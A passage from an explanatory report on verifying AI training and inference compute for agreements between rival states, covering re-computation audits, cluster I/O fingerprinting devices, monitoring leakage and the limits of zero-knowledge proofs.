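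In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured where that line lies. They designed their system for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing AI model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training procedure. The company trains the model, saves copies at intervals, and stores fingerprints of those copies on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the company cannot alter afterwards. The system randomly chooses which sections of the run a committee will repeat only after the fingerprints are stored.

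The committee compares *gradients*, the corrections that training calculates for the model's numbers. Su and colleagues chose gradients over the finished numbers because later steps in the calculation can shrink the traces of a departure from the procedure. They also examine the full spread of differences, since an average can hide a large change in a small part of the model. To set the limit on acceptable differences, they ran the same honest training on different chips and measured how much the gradients differed.

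Researchers tested the system on ten chips with language, image-recognition and image-generation models. It caught every dishonest run they tried. With the training settings fixed, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. When they reused a limit with other data, settings or chips, it rejected 0.055% of honest results on average and 1.1% at worst. The system added 14.3% to the computation required. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of nearly 2,000.

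Even a low error rate can cause an honest developer to fail an audit, because OVIG requires every repeated section to pass. If each honest section had a 0.5% chance of rejection, the developer would have a 39% chance of failing an audit of 100 sections. At the average rate of 0.055%, the chance would be about 5%. Inspectors could reduce this risk by repeating a failed section on another chip before treating the failure as a violation.

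An agreement between rival states would differ from this test in size and in the safeguards it would need. OVIG punishes cheating by keeping a deposit, which would hardly deter a government that wanted a decisive weapon. It also relies on a committee with an honest majority. Because it doesn't keep the trainer's data private in a dispute, states would have to repeat the computations in a facility that both sides trusted to keep secrets. The test's measurements are still useful because any such facility would face the same rounding problem.

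Inference may be easier to repeat than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that a checker who knows certain key settings can reproduce the results of modern inference software down to the last digit. The checker therefore does not need to decide how much innocent difference to allow. This method could help inspectors confirm that chips spent their time answering customers, as their owner said.

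### A design for recording what enters and leaves

Repeating declared work does not reveal work that the owner left out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device, not yet demonstrated, that would make undeclared work harder to use. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

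The device would sit on every cable that connects a group of AI chips to the outside world. It would calculate fingerprints of all the data passing in either direction and send only those to the inspectors, while the owner kept the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the declared work had produced that data.

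The number of random checks inspectors need depends on the smallest share of false records they want to be able to detect, not on the total amount of data. If the owner misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If it misreported 0.01%, the chance would be 27%.

The most original part of the design is how it deals with distrust of the device's chips. A chip that both sides trusted would make the design simpler, but it is very difficult to prove that a chip contains no hidden circuits. Weapons inspectors have the same problem, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) tests an analogue device for protecting a warhead's design partly because digital circuits are too small for anyone to inspect completely. Cankaya and colleagues would split the light in the optical fibre that carries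 the fingerprints, so that the owner receives a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The owner could then confirm that no secrets are leaving with the fingerprints, regardless of who built the chips.

Storage would be a burden. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, and if it ran at full capacity, the owner would have to store more than a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data a day for each link. The device also can't record computing that stays inside the building. It is meant to stop the owner from taking out the results of a secret run, which works only if inspectors guard the site against other connections. Cankaya and colleagues are working on a second set of taps between the chips, which would record some of this computing.

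### How much the monitoring could give away

A power probe doesn't collect code or data directly, but it can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and some of their weights. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from evidence of which parts of a model had processed it. A government might therefore refuse a probe that its rival considered harmless.

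Less frequent readings would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's program lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, and the simulated site meter needs only two readings a second. Negotiators could write a limit on the reading rate into an agreement and have it built into the equipment. They would first want to know how much an expert could still learn from the remaining readings, which these accuracy tests do not measure.

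Some questions, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes, require examining the code. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes having an AI auditor do this, so that the inspector never sees the secret files. The auditor reads them inside a protected processor, answers a limited number of questions, and signs a record of its answers. By the paper's calculation, the limit on questions would keep a hostile inspector from extracting more than about 80 bits of information in one session.

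Eighty bits can encode ten letters of ordinary computer text. But Daley warns that leaks accumulate. A valuable algorithm might fit into two kilobytes, and an inspector who obtained the full 80 bits in every session could collect that much in 200 sessions. The number of bits also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. A rival could learn from a single yes or no that a new training method had worked. The AI auditor may also make mistakes. One version of the system sends some of the secret material to an outside AI company, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept.

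In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that brings private testing closer to ordinary use. The company is working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations to test one of its Gemini models on confidential questions. Cryptography prevents the company from using the questions to prepare later models for the same test. The partners all want the pilot to succeed, so it can show whether the method is practical but not whether it would withstand a hostile participant.

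### What zero-knowledge proofs can and cannot check

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal less than any of these methods, because it shows only that a claim is true. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. She wants to convince him that their colours differ without telling him which is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. She is always right if the colours differ, but if they were the same she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

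For an AI model, mathematical records of its calculations replace the balls, and random questions about those records replace the swaps. This works for small models, but Su and colleagues consider current methods too costly and difficult for routine training of large ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes starting with repeated computations and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

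Proofs that require less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that can detect whether a company answered a request with a substantially different model from the one it promised. The method assumes that the promised model was trained correctly, so it can't check a training run.

Even a perfect proof leaves some information visible. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that an AI service ran the right model, lists what users would still learn, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its replies, and when the company updates the model. The design deliberately hides the total number of requests, which could reveal how much business a company does, but inspectors might need that number if they wanted to account for every chip-hour.

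In October 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proved that some claims have no zero-knowledge proof, even when the checker can take much longer than the original computation. The difficulty arises when a claim's truth depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgement.

In one example, a company says it has a secret molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, invent perfect test results for it, and then follow the proof procedure, sending messages that look the same as an honest company's. The checker could expose the lie only by having that molecule tested, which would require knowing what it was. A proof that stops this kind of cheating therefore has to reveal the molecule. The mathematical result applies to an idealised case in which test results are random, so it rules out a method that works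 for every claim but not proofs of particular claims.

This limit would apply to a claim that experts had judged a secret model safe, but it might not apply to a claim that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, if the proof needed only the run's records.

The researchers also found a way round the limit. If the outside source adds a digital signature to each answer, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim. A laboratory could sign its test results, and a power meter could sign its readings. The checker then learns nothing more about the secret, but the source sees every question it is asked and could sign false answers. Two rival governments would therefore need experts whom both trusted to judge honestly and keep what they saw secret.
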